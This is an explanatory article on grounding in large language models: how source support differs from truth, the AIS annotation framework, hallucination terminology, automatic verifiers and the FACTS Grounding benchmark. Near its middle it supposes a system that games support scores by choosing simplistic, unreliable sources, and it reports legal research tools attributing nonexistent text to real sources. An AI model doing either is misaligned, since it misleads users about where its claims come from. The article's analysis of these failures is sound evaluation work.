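# Fact grounding in large language models: answering information-seeking questions from sources

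## What grounding means and how it differs from factual accuracy

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text in reply to requests after training on a very large body of existing writing. An answer from such a model is grounded when an identified source supports every factual claim in it. The source might be a contract that the user pasted in or a web page found by a search. Grounding differs from factual accuracy, which is whether the claims are true. An answer that repeats an error in the source is grounded but inaccurate, while one that adds a true fact missing from the source is accurate but not fully grounded.

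Suppose someone who does not know the answer asks: "What was George Harrison's first solo album, and when did it come out?" The model receives this document along with the question:

> George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943. His first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1969.

The document has one error. The album came out in November 1968, according to the Wikipedia passage that *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses for a similar example. An answer consists of claims, the smallest statements a reader can check separately, and each claim falls into one of four cases.

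| Claim in the answer | Does the document support it? | Is it true? | Grounding test | Accuracy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*. | Yes | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| It came out in November 1969. | Yes | No | Pass | Fail |
| It came out in November 1968. | No | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| It came out in May 1970. | No | No | Fail | Fail |

The two tests give the same result for the title and the May date, but not for the November dates. A model that answers "November 1968" is correct but fails the grounding test, because the source says "November 1969". A model that copies the source's date passes the grounding test but gives the asker the wrong date.

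A source supports a claim, roughly, if a reader would accept the claim with "according to the source" in front of it. This test allows simple inference, so the error in the document can carry over into other answers. If the user then asks how old Harrison was when the album came out, the answer based on the document is 26, which is grounded even though he was actually 25. A claim can also be ungrounded without contradicting the source. For example, "Harrison played lead guitar in the Beatles" is true but ungrounded here, because the document doesn't mention the Beatles.

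Researchers count an answer as an error if it contradicts the source, even when the answer is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for unsupported output, uses a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, "Paris" is marked as an error.

### Where the answers come from

A model can produce any of the three dates because of how it generates text. It handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes, training compares the model's prediction with the token that came next in a real text, then adjusts the model's parameters, which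 are numerical weights, to make that token more probable in that context. GPT-3, a model from 2020, already had more than a hundred billion parameters.

Repeating this adjustment over a large part of the public internet leaves a good deal of information about the world in the model's weights. This information is called the model's parametric knowledge, or memory. The model can produce "November 1968" from memory, without being given a document. But its memory doesn't cover events after its training text ends. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training text stopped in September 2023. It names the Tokyo Games of 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics, which was out of date by the time they wrote.

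Next-token prediction does not directly reward truth. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that it may teach a model many facts, but it encourages text that is generally plausible. For example, "May 1970" is a plausible date for a record by a Beatle, whether or not it is correct. Developers therefore follow the initial training with post-training, in which they train the model further on sample answers and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Jacovi and colleagues say that post-training can steer a model towards accuracy, though this sometimes reduces its creativity and novelty, which developers also want.

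"November 1969" comes from the context, which is everything the model receives before it answers: instructions, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. The context window is the maximum amount of context a model can take in at once. The Harrison document would fill a few dozen tokens of it. The documents in Jacovi and colleagues' FACTS Grounding test average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000.

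Often the user has no document to supply, and a retrieval step finds one. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of research tools sold to lawyers, describes how a search system selects relevant passages from a large collection and the model then receives them along with the question. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The study compares it to an open-book exam. A closed-book model asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* answers from memory, and for a more obscure case it may produce a year that only looks right. A retrieval system looks the case up first.

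A model that is given a source can still draw on what it learned in training. In the Harrison question, the date in the context is 1969, but the date stored in the model's weights is very likely 1968. This is called a knowledge conflict, and the date in the answer depends on the model, the wording of the instructions and many other factors.

### Two kinds of factuality

Jacovi and colleagues, most of them at Google, published the FACTS Grounding test in January 2025. They define "factuality" as a model's ability to give accurate answers when the user wants to learn something, and they distinguish two kinds. The first is judged against the document in the prompt, and the second against external sources and general world knowledge. Only the second is factual accuracy in the ordinary sense. FACTS Grounding measures the first, and the model may not use outside knowledge even where it conflicts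 with the document. The test's "factuality score" would reward "November 1969" and penalise "November 1968".

Most common tasks are judged against either the given context or world knowledge. Summaries and answers about a supplied document are judged against the text provided, while answers to closed-book questions, which the model must answer from memory alone, are judged against world knowledge.

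Web search is harder to classify. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which extends the earlier test into a suite of four, puts it under world knowledge, next to memory. That makes sense if only the final answer is checked. But a search tool also loads web pages into the context, and the answer usually cites them, so a reader can ask both whether the claim is true and whether the cited page supports it. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), an audit of automatic scoring methods, notes that an answer can be correct while its citations fail to support it. The November 1968 row in the Harrison table, with a footnote attached, would be an example.

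Cheng and colleagues say that practical uses typically rely on both kinds, and give the analysis of financial reports as an example. One of their image questions also requires both. It shows a photograph of a locomotive with the number 2203 on its front and asks what it is and what year it was introduced. The number is visible in the photograph, but the year, 1949, is not, so an answer limited to what the photograph supports would leave the second part of the question unanswered.

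Legal research tools make both kinds of error, with more at stake. Magesh and colleagues graded each reply from these tools separately for correctness and groundedness, and counted it as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a proposition. Westlaw's tool attributed a nonexistent paragraph about deadlines to the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, and the legal point was probably wrong as well. Lexis+ AI made a different kind of error when it answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs*. The answer represented *Casey* fairly but was wrong about current law.

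These products date from 2024 and may no longer make the same errors, but the confusion in their marketing is more lasting. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Read narrowly, it guaranteed only that the linked cases exist, so a link to *Casey* would qualify.

### Faithfulness, hallucination and other names

The vocabulary developed piecemeal, and the same words still mean different things in different papers. "Grounding" can also mean the work two speakers do to reach a shared understanding, as *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (Chandu, Bisk and Black, 2021) explains. It can also mean the link between symbols and the things they stand for, which is the main concern of Coelho Mollo and Millière.

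Before "grounding" became the common term in research on summaries and translations, people there spoke of faithfulness: a text is faithful if it stays consistent with its source. A much-cited account is that of Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They took 500 BBC articles, had four systems write a one-sentence summary of each, and asked three annotators per summary to mark every stretch of words that the article did not support. They called such a stretch a hallucination, with the article as the standard, and sorted hallucinations by where the material came from:

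- An intrinsic error misuses material that is in the source. One article named Sadiq Khan as the likely Labour candidate for mayor of London, and a system turned him into a "former London mayor".
- An extrinsic error adds material that the source does not contain. Another system gave the candidate Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained at least one hallucination, and most of these hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning they added information that wasn't in the source. Maynez and colleagues then had annotators check the marked summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false as well as unsupported. These figures are from 2020 and describe systems far weaker than current ones. Researchers still use the intrinsic and extrinsic categories, though some later papers define them differently.

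Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, redefined intrinsic errors as those that contradict the source and extrinsic errors as those that the source can neither confirm nor refute. By that definition, "November 1968" in the Harrison example is an intrinsic error, even though it is true, and the remark about the Beatles is an extrinsic one. Ji and colleagues also found that researchers disagreed about what "factuality" meant. Some measured it against the world, while others measured it against the source document, which makes it the same as faithfulness.

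In 2025, Bang and colleagues changed the definition again, reserving "extrinsic hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and treating factuality as a separate problem. Under this definition, the out-of-date answer about Tokyo is not a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned. This is a reasonable way to study the model, because it separates a failure to reproduce the training text from a gap in that text. But it is of little use to the person who asked, who cannot inspect the training data. For that person, training data does not count as a source because it is not identifiable.

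Much of the field still uses a simpler pair of terms, "factuality hallucination" for conflict with the world and "faithfulness hallucination" for conflict with the input. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses this division, as does *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for keeping a model's output close to its source. A reader therefore learns very little from the word "hallucination" unless the writer says which standard applies.

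"Faithfulness" has another sense in work on citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model relied on that document. A model might produce the title *Wonderwall Music* from memory and then cite the Harrison document for it. The citation would be correct and the claim grounded, but the citation would be unfaithful because it would misleadingly suggest that the model got the title from the document.

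### Wanting grounding without a guarantee of truth

One reason to accept a test that passes "November 1969" is that the reader can check the answer. A doubtful reader can open the attached source and compare it with others, but has only the model's answer to go on when it gives "November 1968" from memory. Rashkin and colleagues base their framework on this ability to check. They assess whether an identified source supports a statement, rather than whether the statement is true, so that users and designers can see how far the support goes. The quality of the source has to be measured separately.

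That division of labour also makes the testing feasible. Two careful people reading the Harrison document will usually agree on what it supports. Bang and colleagues observe that, for claims about the world at large, settling what should count as the truth can be difficult and even controversial.

Sources are also easier to correct than models. If a document gives the wrong year, correcting it fixes the next grounded answer, whereas a wrong year in the model's weights stays there until someone retrains or edits the model. This advantage is obvious for information that changes daily. Chandu and colleagues give the example of a weather report system that queries a database its designers assume is accurate. They object that real conversations often lack such an agreed starting point. But an organisation that maintains its own records already knows how to keep them accurate.

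Sometimes the question is about what the document says. A lawyer who asks what delivery date a contract sets needs the date as written, even if it is a typing error, because the error may be what the parties are disputing. An analyst who asks what profit a company reported needs the reported figure, even if the company has since restated it. A model that silently corrected either one would mislead the user. Magesh and colleagues judged legal research against the facts of the world, but they concede that the input would be the more important standard for contract analysis or document summarisation.

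The person who asked about George Harrison wanted the correct date, whatever a document said. On this view, grounding is valuable only when it leads to true answers. Maynez and colleagues took a similar position, arguing that a summary may add background knowledge as long as the result is factual. One of their findings supports this. Besides the four systems, they tested the introductory sentences that BBC journalists had written for the same articles, and 76.9% of these contained material that the article did not support, about the same share as for the systems. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' sentences were true but did not check them. If they were right, a strict test of faithfulness barely separates true sentences by professional journalists from the output of a system that got Zac Goldsmith's name wrong.

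The easy reply in 2020 was that nine in ten of the additions models made when summarising news were false, so allowing additions mostly meant allowing fabrication. That reply has weakened as models have become better at recalling facts. By the end of 2025, the best model in Cheng and colleagues' suite could answer 76.4% of a set of closed-book questions chosen for their difficulty. The two figures come from different tasks and aren't directly comparable, but strict grounding now clearly excludes more true information than it used to. It also still excludes many false claims, and a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell the true additions from the false ones.

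A model could compromise by reporting the document and flagging the doubt: "The document gives November 1969, but other accounts give November 1968." Most people would probably prefer that to either date alone. Rules like those of FACTS Grounding would still count it as a fault, because the second date comes from outside the document. Bang and colleagues leave it to whoever builds the system to decide whether obeying the instruction or getting the fact right matters more. That decision is easy for the contract, but the objection seems right for Harrison, where the case for grounding depends on how good the sources are and whether anyone opens them.

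## How to decide whether a source supports a statement

Rashkin and colleagues proposed the test of putting "according to the source" in front of a claim. They formally defined it as Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) and trained people to apply the definition. They needed more than the phrase because many sentences in an answer are incomplete when read alone. For example, no one can check "He was 25 years old" against a source without knowing which man and what time it refers to.

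### The definition

The simplest case is a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was written. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is one. Harrison died on 29 November 2001, so a passage with that date supports the sentence in 2021 but not in 2010. AIS therefore always applies to a pair (*s*, *t*) of a sentence *s* and a time *t*. "George Harrison was 25 years old" isn't a standalone proposition because it leaves out when he was 25.

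AIS requires the system that wrote the sentence to also supply its sources, so an answer without a source fails even if a page somewhere would have supported it. The sources are a set *P* of parts of some larger collection, such as one or more paragraphs from Wikipedia. The pair (*s*, *t*) is attributable to *P* if a "generic hearer" would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

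Rashkin and colleagues illustrate the rest of the definition with a short dialogue. A user asks what George Harrison's first solo album was, and the system answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old Harrison was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old".

Before anyone can test that reply, it needs to be rewritten as an explicature, which in linguistics is a paraphrase that keeps a sentence's meaning without depending on the conversation around it. Here the explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". It would be the same if the system had replied only "25 years old".

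The source is a Wikipedia paragraph, this time with the correct dates. It gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and lists his debut album as released in November 1968. It doesn't give his age at the release, so the reader has to work out that he was 25 by subtracting 1943 from 1968 and noting that his birthday had already passed by November. Rashkin and colleagues accept this as support.

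Some replies never reach that stage. "The band was The Beatles", as an answer to the question about Harrison's age, has no clear meaning because nobody has mentioned a band. "Have you heard that album?" is perfectly clear, but it is a question, so there is nothing for a source to support. The full definition has four conditions:

1. The system supplies *P* along with the sentence.
2. A reader can interpret the sentence in its context.
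3. The explicature of the sentence is a standalone proposition.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*" followed by the explicature.

### Asking people to apply it

Rashkin and colleagues used a team of nine paid annotators in Hyderabad in place of a generic hearer. None had a background in linguistics. Five of them judged each output in two stages. They first saw the output and any earlier conversation, without the source, and said whether they could interpret all of the output. If they could, they then saw the source and said whether it fully supported all of the information in the output, so one unsupported detail was enough to fail the whole output.

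The source stayed hidden at first because a reader who sees it can use it to work out who an unclear "he" refers to, without noticing that the answer was unclear.

The outputs came from four datasets. The table shows how often pairs of annotators gave the same label, followed by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

| Dataset | Task | Interpretable: agreement (alpha) | Supported: agreement (alpha) |
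|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | Answering questions in a conversation | 96% (0.91) | 89% (0.76) |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Informal conversation based on Wikipedia | 93% (0.60) | 88% (0.79) |
| CNN/DM | Summarising news articles | 80% (0.46) | 89% (0.69) |
| ToTTo | Describing part of a table in a sentence | 95% (0.84) | 92% (0.74) |

In every task, annotators agreed fairly well, as measured by alpha, on whether a source supported a statement. Agreement was lowest for news summaries, which also took the longest to judge. By the end of the study, annotators spent about 264 seconds on each summary and 73 seconds on each conversational answer.

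The scores also fell, as they should, when the researchers withheld the source. For models trained further on QReCC, annotators found support for 87% to 88% of the interpretable answers when the model had received the document, but only 22% to 25% when it had not. These were small models from several years ago, so the percentages are out of date.

Agreement with experts was lower. Two of the paper's authors rated 50 examples each from QReCC and CNN/DM. On support, the annotators' alpha against them was 0.54 for QReCC and 0.61 for CNN/DM. On whether the CNN/DM summaries were interpretable, it was −0.04, no better than chance. The experts were usually stricter. In one case, the answer said that John Mayer had created a charity, but the document's sentence about this named him only as "mayer". The annotators accepted the answer and the experts did not. The nine annotators were colleagues who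 trained together, so they would have come to share habits as well as rules, and their agreement with one another probably overstates how well strangers would agree.

### Borderline cases

When an inference involves adding up numbers, the difficult part is usually what else the reader must know or assume. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a passage gives the running times of three films: 178 minutes for *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. The claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. They must also assume that all the figures are for the theatrical editions, although the passage specifies this only for *The Fellowship of the Ring*. Rashkin and colleagues list the example as a hard case and don't rule on it.

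Every reader needs some background knowledge. Even the Harrison passage requires it, because the passage refers to "his debut solo album" and the reader has to work out whose album that is. A workable rule is that background knowledge may help a reader understand the source but may not add a fact to the answer. One QReCC answer said that "You'll Never Walk Alone" came from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The document named the musical but not the year, so the answer failed. The rule is harder to apply to the film trilogy, because knowing which films belong to it is partly understanding the title and partly an extra fact.

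*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) presents a benchmark for summaries with a separate class, "Out-Dependent", for content that a reader can verify only with outside knowledge. Even GPT-5, a leading model at the time, produced unfaithful content at a rate of about 6%, and the models in the study also regularly produced Out-Dependent content.

A source does not support a paraphrase that claims more than the source says. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues' guidelines, a document says the New York subway opened in 1904. It supports the answer "1904" but not "late 1904". A document that said "late 1904" would support "1904", because an answer may be less specific than its source.

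The same reasoning applies to hedges. If a medical article says that a drug "may reduce" headaches, an answer that it "reduces" them presents a possibility as a finding. Under the guidelines, an answer fails if it is misleadingly worded or changes even slight details. The guidelines also include a question from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network: would the source agree with this interpretation? A researcher who wrote "may reduce" would not agree with "reduces". An annotator in a hurry could easily miss the change, because the drug and the symptom both match.

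Because *P* is a set, a claim can also draw on several passages. One page might give Harrison's date of birth and another the album's release date. The reader then has to be confident that both pages are about the same person, which is not always obvious. When an answer named Ann Veneman but the document mentioned only "she" and "veneman", three of the five annotators said the claim was unsupported.

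Combining statements can also change their meaning. A source may support each of two sentences, but placing one after the other can suggest a false order of events. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had annotators judge whole summaries.

Passages may also contradict each other, and AIS has no specific rule for that. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) had annotators use the label "Cannot tell from evidence" both when the evidence conflicted and when it covered only part of a claim. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), which covers a shared test of retrieval systems, uses "partial support" for a sentence that its source backs only in part. This label distinguishes a mostly supported sentence from a fabricated one, whereas both fail under AIS.

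Some sentences don't need support. AIS excludes questions and commands but doesn't settle how to treat small talk. In the Wizard of Wikipedia data, only 15.6% of the replies written by people passed AIS, because the writers had added remarks that nobody expects a citation for, such as "my parents are from kentucky!"

Opinions are harder to judge. Under Rashkin and colleagues' guidelines, an answer that calls Louis XIV "a very good person" fails because the document contains no such judgement. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), which is about factual accuracy rather than grounding, would label a subjective opinion "Unevaluable". Failing the answer seems better when it cites a source, because a reader may attribute the opinion to that source.

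### Why careful readers disagree

Rashkin and colleagues say that users of AIS must decide how much inference to allow, because its definition doesn't set a level of confidence. They told their own annotators to apply the test strictly and make no assumptions beyond the text.

Later studies word the rule differently. The annotators in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* accept a claim if the evidence "states or clearly implies every part of it". *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) requires the source to unambiguously contain the information or explicitly entail it. Harrison's age should pass under either rule, because only one age fits the two dates. The running time of the trilogy might pass under "clearly implies" but would probably fail the stricter rule in the health paper.

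A clear rule still leaves room for interpretation. Subbiah, Kim and colleagues studied summaries of amateur writers' short stories in *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025). One summary described an alien abduction, but the story mentioned only "strange figure(s)". Readers disagreed about the summary without misreading the story. Many thought aliens were a reasonable conclusion, while others pointed out that the story never confirms it.

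Three annotators judged each claim in these summaries. All three agreed on 73% of the claims written by language models and 76% of those written by graduate students. The difference was not statistically significant, so the ambiguity isn't limited to machine-written text.

To test whether ambiguity caused the disagreement, Subbiah and colleagues had a model write clear and ambiguous versions of claims. All three annotators agreed on 56% of the clear claims and 27% of the ambiguous ones. The 56% is low for claims meant to be clear, and the researchers attributed much of the remaining disagreement to annotator error. Having a model rewrite ambiguous claims, for instance by changing "aliens" back to "strange figures", raised agreement by 21 percentage points.

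The problem also occurs outside fiction. *FECT* (2025) examined claims about transcripts of customer service calls. Evaluators could agree that a customer was satisfied when the messages clearly implied it. They disagreed when a claim described a customer as frustrated but the transcript showed only concern. They also disagreed about whether "I'm happy with the coverage of the new plan" meant that coverage was the reason for the customer's choice.

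Deliberate errors are easier to judge. In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a model insert a single error into answers and summaries in four languages, then showed annotators the original and edited versions side by side. Agreement ranged from 0.74 in Hindi to 0.83 in English on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. These figures are of little use for predicting agreement on cases such as the aliens, where annotators have no error-free original for comparison.

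Automatic judges can also disagree with people about the statements that people disagree on among themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text labelling in general, found that models and people disagreed mostly on texts that people had labelled differently from one another.

Some labels are too generous, though. Under the strict rule, one unsupported sentence fails a whole summary, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people pass a summary when most of it is right. They had five language models score each sentence in four existing benchmarks, then compared the scores with the single label people had given each summary. On two benchmarks, the human labels tracked the average sentence score more closely than the lowest score with all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five.

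Because the models could be wrong, Zhang and colleagues had an annotator check a sample of summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged the same sentences. The annotator confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as errors. The sample is small, but people had missed these errors, and most were not matters of interpretation. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators also gave one label to each output, so they may have been similarly lenient with long summaries.

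Asking about one claim at a time should reduce that kind of oversight. It won't settle whether the strange figures were aliens. In that case, an "ambiguous" label, which Subbiah and colleagues use, is more honest than a forced yes or no. The result also depends on how a study combines its annotators' labels. Rashkin and colleagues took the majority view. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, a judgement of "supported" or "refuted" overrides "not enough information" because it comes with evidence. That makes sense if the other annotators overlooked a passage. But if one annotator decides the figures were aliens and two find too little evidence, this rule would record the claim as supported.

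### When the source is wrong

Rashkin and colleagues instruct annotators to ignore whether a source is correct or trustworthy, because they leave source quality to a separate measure. They assume that a working system can choose reliable sources. They consider checking an answer against a known source necessary but not sufficient.

An answer can pass this test and still mislead people if it faithfully reports a bad source. Suppose someone asks whether a herbal supplement lowers blood pressure, and the assistant replies that it does, with a link to a page by the company that sells it. The answer passes because "According to the manufacturer's page, the supplement lowers blood pressure" is true. But the person sees only "the supplement lowers blood pressure", without the attribution that the test adds and that would have made them suspicious.

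AIS addresses part of this problem. If a page repeats a rumour in order to refute it, an answer that presents the rumour as the page's own view misrepresents the source and should fail. So should an answer that leaves out doubts the source expresses. The objection still applies when a source confidently states something false.

Even then, scoring support and source quality separately helps developers find the fault. If annotators marked the supplement answer as unsupported, developers might try to improve how the model reads, even though it had read the page correctly. A separate score for source quality would show that the problem was the choice of page.

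However, AIS lets the system choose *P*, and the web has a page for almost any claim. A system built only to score well on support could pick pages with bold, simple statements, which are easy to repeat accurately. A careful medical review is full of qualifications, and each one the answer omits is a reason to judge it unsupported. The support score alone could therefore reward a system for choosing the manufacturer's page over the review.

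So the separation is a sound way to measure, provided that someone also assesses the sources. Keeping the attribution in the answer would help the person asking just as much, as in "The manufacturer says that the supplement lowers blood pressure, but the page cites no trials."

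## How grounding is scored automatically

Human judgement is too slow for comparing many models. Working at the pace of Rashkin and colleagues' annotators, who judged news summaries, a team of five would need about 630 hours of work to judge one model's answers to the 1,719 requests in FACTS Grounding. Researchers therefore use software, usually another language model, for most of the scoring.

Most methods split an answer into claims, find the parts of the source relevant to each claim, decide whether they support it, and combine the decisions into a score. Suppose a model receives the faulty Harrison document, which dates the album to November 1969, and answers, "Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*. It came out in November 1968, when he was 25." The document supports only one of the three claims, the title. It contradicts the release date, and its dates imply that Harrison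 was 26, not 25.

### Choices at each step

The rules for splitting text into claims affect the score. *RankJudge* (2026) generates tests for judge models, language models prompted to decide whether a source supports an answer or claim. Under one of its prompts, the judge extracts one to five claims from each turn of a conversation, leaving out small talk and hedges. It also leaves out statements that something is absent, such as "the document doesn't name the record label", unless the source directly contradicts them. These rules prevent a lot of pointless checking, but a judge that applied the rule about hedges too broadly could drop the "may" from "may reduce headaches" and then check a stronger claim than the one made.

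Some studies check a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) examined whether the supplied passages supported each step of a model's written reasoning. In their test set, 49.5% of the reasoning chains with at least one unsupported step still reached the correct final answer, so checking only the answer would have missed those steps. Pham and colleagues chose chains on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the share may differ in ordinary use.

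Finding the evidence is easy when the source is a paragraph, because the judge can read all of it. With a long document, a system may pick out an excerpt for each claim, and the excerpt can leave out information needed to check the claim. For example, if the excerpt contains "he was born on 25 February 1943" but not the sentence that names Harrison, a strict judge should reject a claim about Harrison's birthday.

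Instructions for deciding support vary as much for judge models as for human annotators. The *RankJudge* prompt allows reasonable inferences that combine several statements. Under one of Jacovi and colleagues' prompts for FACTS Grounding, the judge must be very strict and accept a sentence only on "straightforward, indisputable" evidence. If the source has the correct dates, Harrison's age of 25 should pass under the first prompt, but it could fail under the second because no excerpt states it.

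The simplest way to combine the decisions is to report the share of claims that pass. *MedRiskEval* (2025), a set of medical tests, does this by sentence. A stricter method fails the whole answer if any claim fails. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which trains a model to split answers into claims, uses a method between these two in strictness. It accepts an answer if the harmonic mean of the claims' support scores (the number of claims divided by the sum of 1/score) is above 0.5.

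A low score pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. If nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.86 but the harmonic mean is 0.34, so the answer fails. With 29 claims at 0.95 and one at 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.59 and the answer passes. One low-scoring claim is therefore less likely to make a longer answer fail.

### From entailment classifiers to small verifiers

The first automatic checkers were entailment classifiers. Researchers had built them for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. To test grounding, they used the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), Falke and colleagues were the first to try this on summaries, in 2019, and found that the standard training data transferred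 poorly. Much of that data paired single sentences, so it did little to prepare classifiers to compare a summary with a whole article.

Better classifiers followed, including FactCC in 2020, SummaC in 2022 and AlignScore in 2023. FActScore, also from 2023, splits long answers into "atomic facts" and checks each one. It measures precision, the share of these facts that the source supports.

In 2024, MiniCheck showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims could match GPT-4 at judging whether a source supports a claim. A model that does this is often called a verifier. MiniCheck's developers also compiled LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims with source documents and human labels. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* says the collection tests "whether statements are supported by evidence documents".

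The test set of LLM-AggreFact now has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. People labelled 78% of them as supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would be right 78% of the time. The leaderboard therefore uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so accepting every claim scores 50%.

| System | Year | Size | Balanced accuracy |
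|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 2023 | 355 million parameters | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 2024 | not published | 75.9 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 77.4 |
| ThinknCheck | 2026 | 1 billion | 78.1 |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 27 billion | 79.5 |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | three models combined | 79.5 |

The first four scores come from *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) and the last two from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson are founders of the company that sells GauntletScore. They keep its code and the identities of its three models secret, so others can't rerun the system. Others can still check the score, because Hobbs and Hinson published the system's verdict on every test claim.

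Scores on this measure have risen slowly since 2024. The best is only about two points above MiniCheck-7B's, and the top five systems on the leaderboard in November 2026 were within a point of each other. Hobbs and Hinson's score has a 95% interval about two points wide, so differences among those systems mean little. Labeling errors may partly limit scores, since people sometimes approve summaries that contain errors. On ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, all the leading systems score around 60.

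Smaller checkers have improved more. ThinknCheck, which has one billion parameters and writes a short explanation before its verdict, slightly outscores MiniCheck-7B on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. When Rao and colleagues trained the same model to give only the verdict, its score fell to 57.5. However, they trained ThinknCheck on the benchmark's development split, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with the datasets. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims outside the benchmark, ThinknCheck scored 64.7 and MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0, the same as chance.

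ThinknCheck and MiniCheck-7B both did badly at arithmetic. Rao and colleagues turned school maths problems into short documents, each with a correct and an incorrect claim about the answer. ThinknCheck judged 52.2% of these claims correctly and MiniCheck-7B 51.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Training on a few hundred such claims and some scientific ones raised accuracy to 61.0%. A small verifier could therefore misjudge claims that depend on arithmetic, such as Harrison's age or the running time of the film trilogy, even when people agree about them.

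A single balanced accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of error a checker makes. Two of the commercial models inside GauntletScore, used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 66% of unsupported ones. The combined system checks each claim part by part and counts evidence against it only when two models agree. It caught 77% of unsupported claims but accepted 82% of supported ones.

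Checking part by part helped most on summaries of news articles, which often contain a single wrong detail among correct ones. The combined system caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its models alone caught 21. But the combined system did worse than that model on claims from Wikipedia, often because it rejected a fair paraphrase or failed to confirm a claim when a trivial detail was missing.

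Longer documents are harder too. The same model's balanced accuracy was 80.2 for sources under 200 words and 74.7 for sources of 800 words or more. The mix of datasets changes with length, so length may not explain the whole difference. For FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues used large general-purpose models as judges rather than specialised classifiers, because some classifiers could take in only short texts and others couldn't do the necessary reasoning.

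### How FACTS Grounding works

Google DeepMind (2024) announced FACTS Grounding, a test with 1,719 examples. Each has a document, a user's request and an instruction to rely only on the document. Google published 860 examples and kept the other 859 private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the test.

People wrote the requests based on web documents about finance, technology, retail, medicine and law, averaging 2,500 tokens and reaching at most 32,000. Each request needed a long reply, such as an explanation, a summary or a rewritten document. In one example, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows. The user mentions a sister in New York, then asks how the robots work and what they mean for the people who do that work.

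The writers avoided requests that needed creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, and the researchers removed any that remained. This makes the verdicts easier to defend, because fewer of them depend on a disputed inference. But a good score therefore doesn't show whether a model can correctly combine figures from a company's accounts.

The documents come from the public web, so models may have seen some of them in training. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new and that training on next-token prediction doesn't directly reward sticking to a given document. This is a fair answer to the concern that models have memorised the test. But a model that learned about a subject in training could still draw part of its answer from that training instead of the document, and the judges would pass that part wherever the document agreed with it.

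An answer passes only if the prompt supports every claim in it, except those that need no support, such as a greeting. One unsupported claim fails even a long answer.

In version 1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every answer. A model's score from one judge is the percentage of its answers that pass, and its overall score is the average of the three judges' scores. Jacovi and colleagues chose each judge's prompt by testing seven prompts on about 400 answers that people had labelled.

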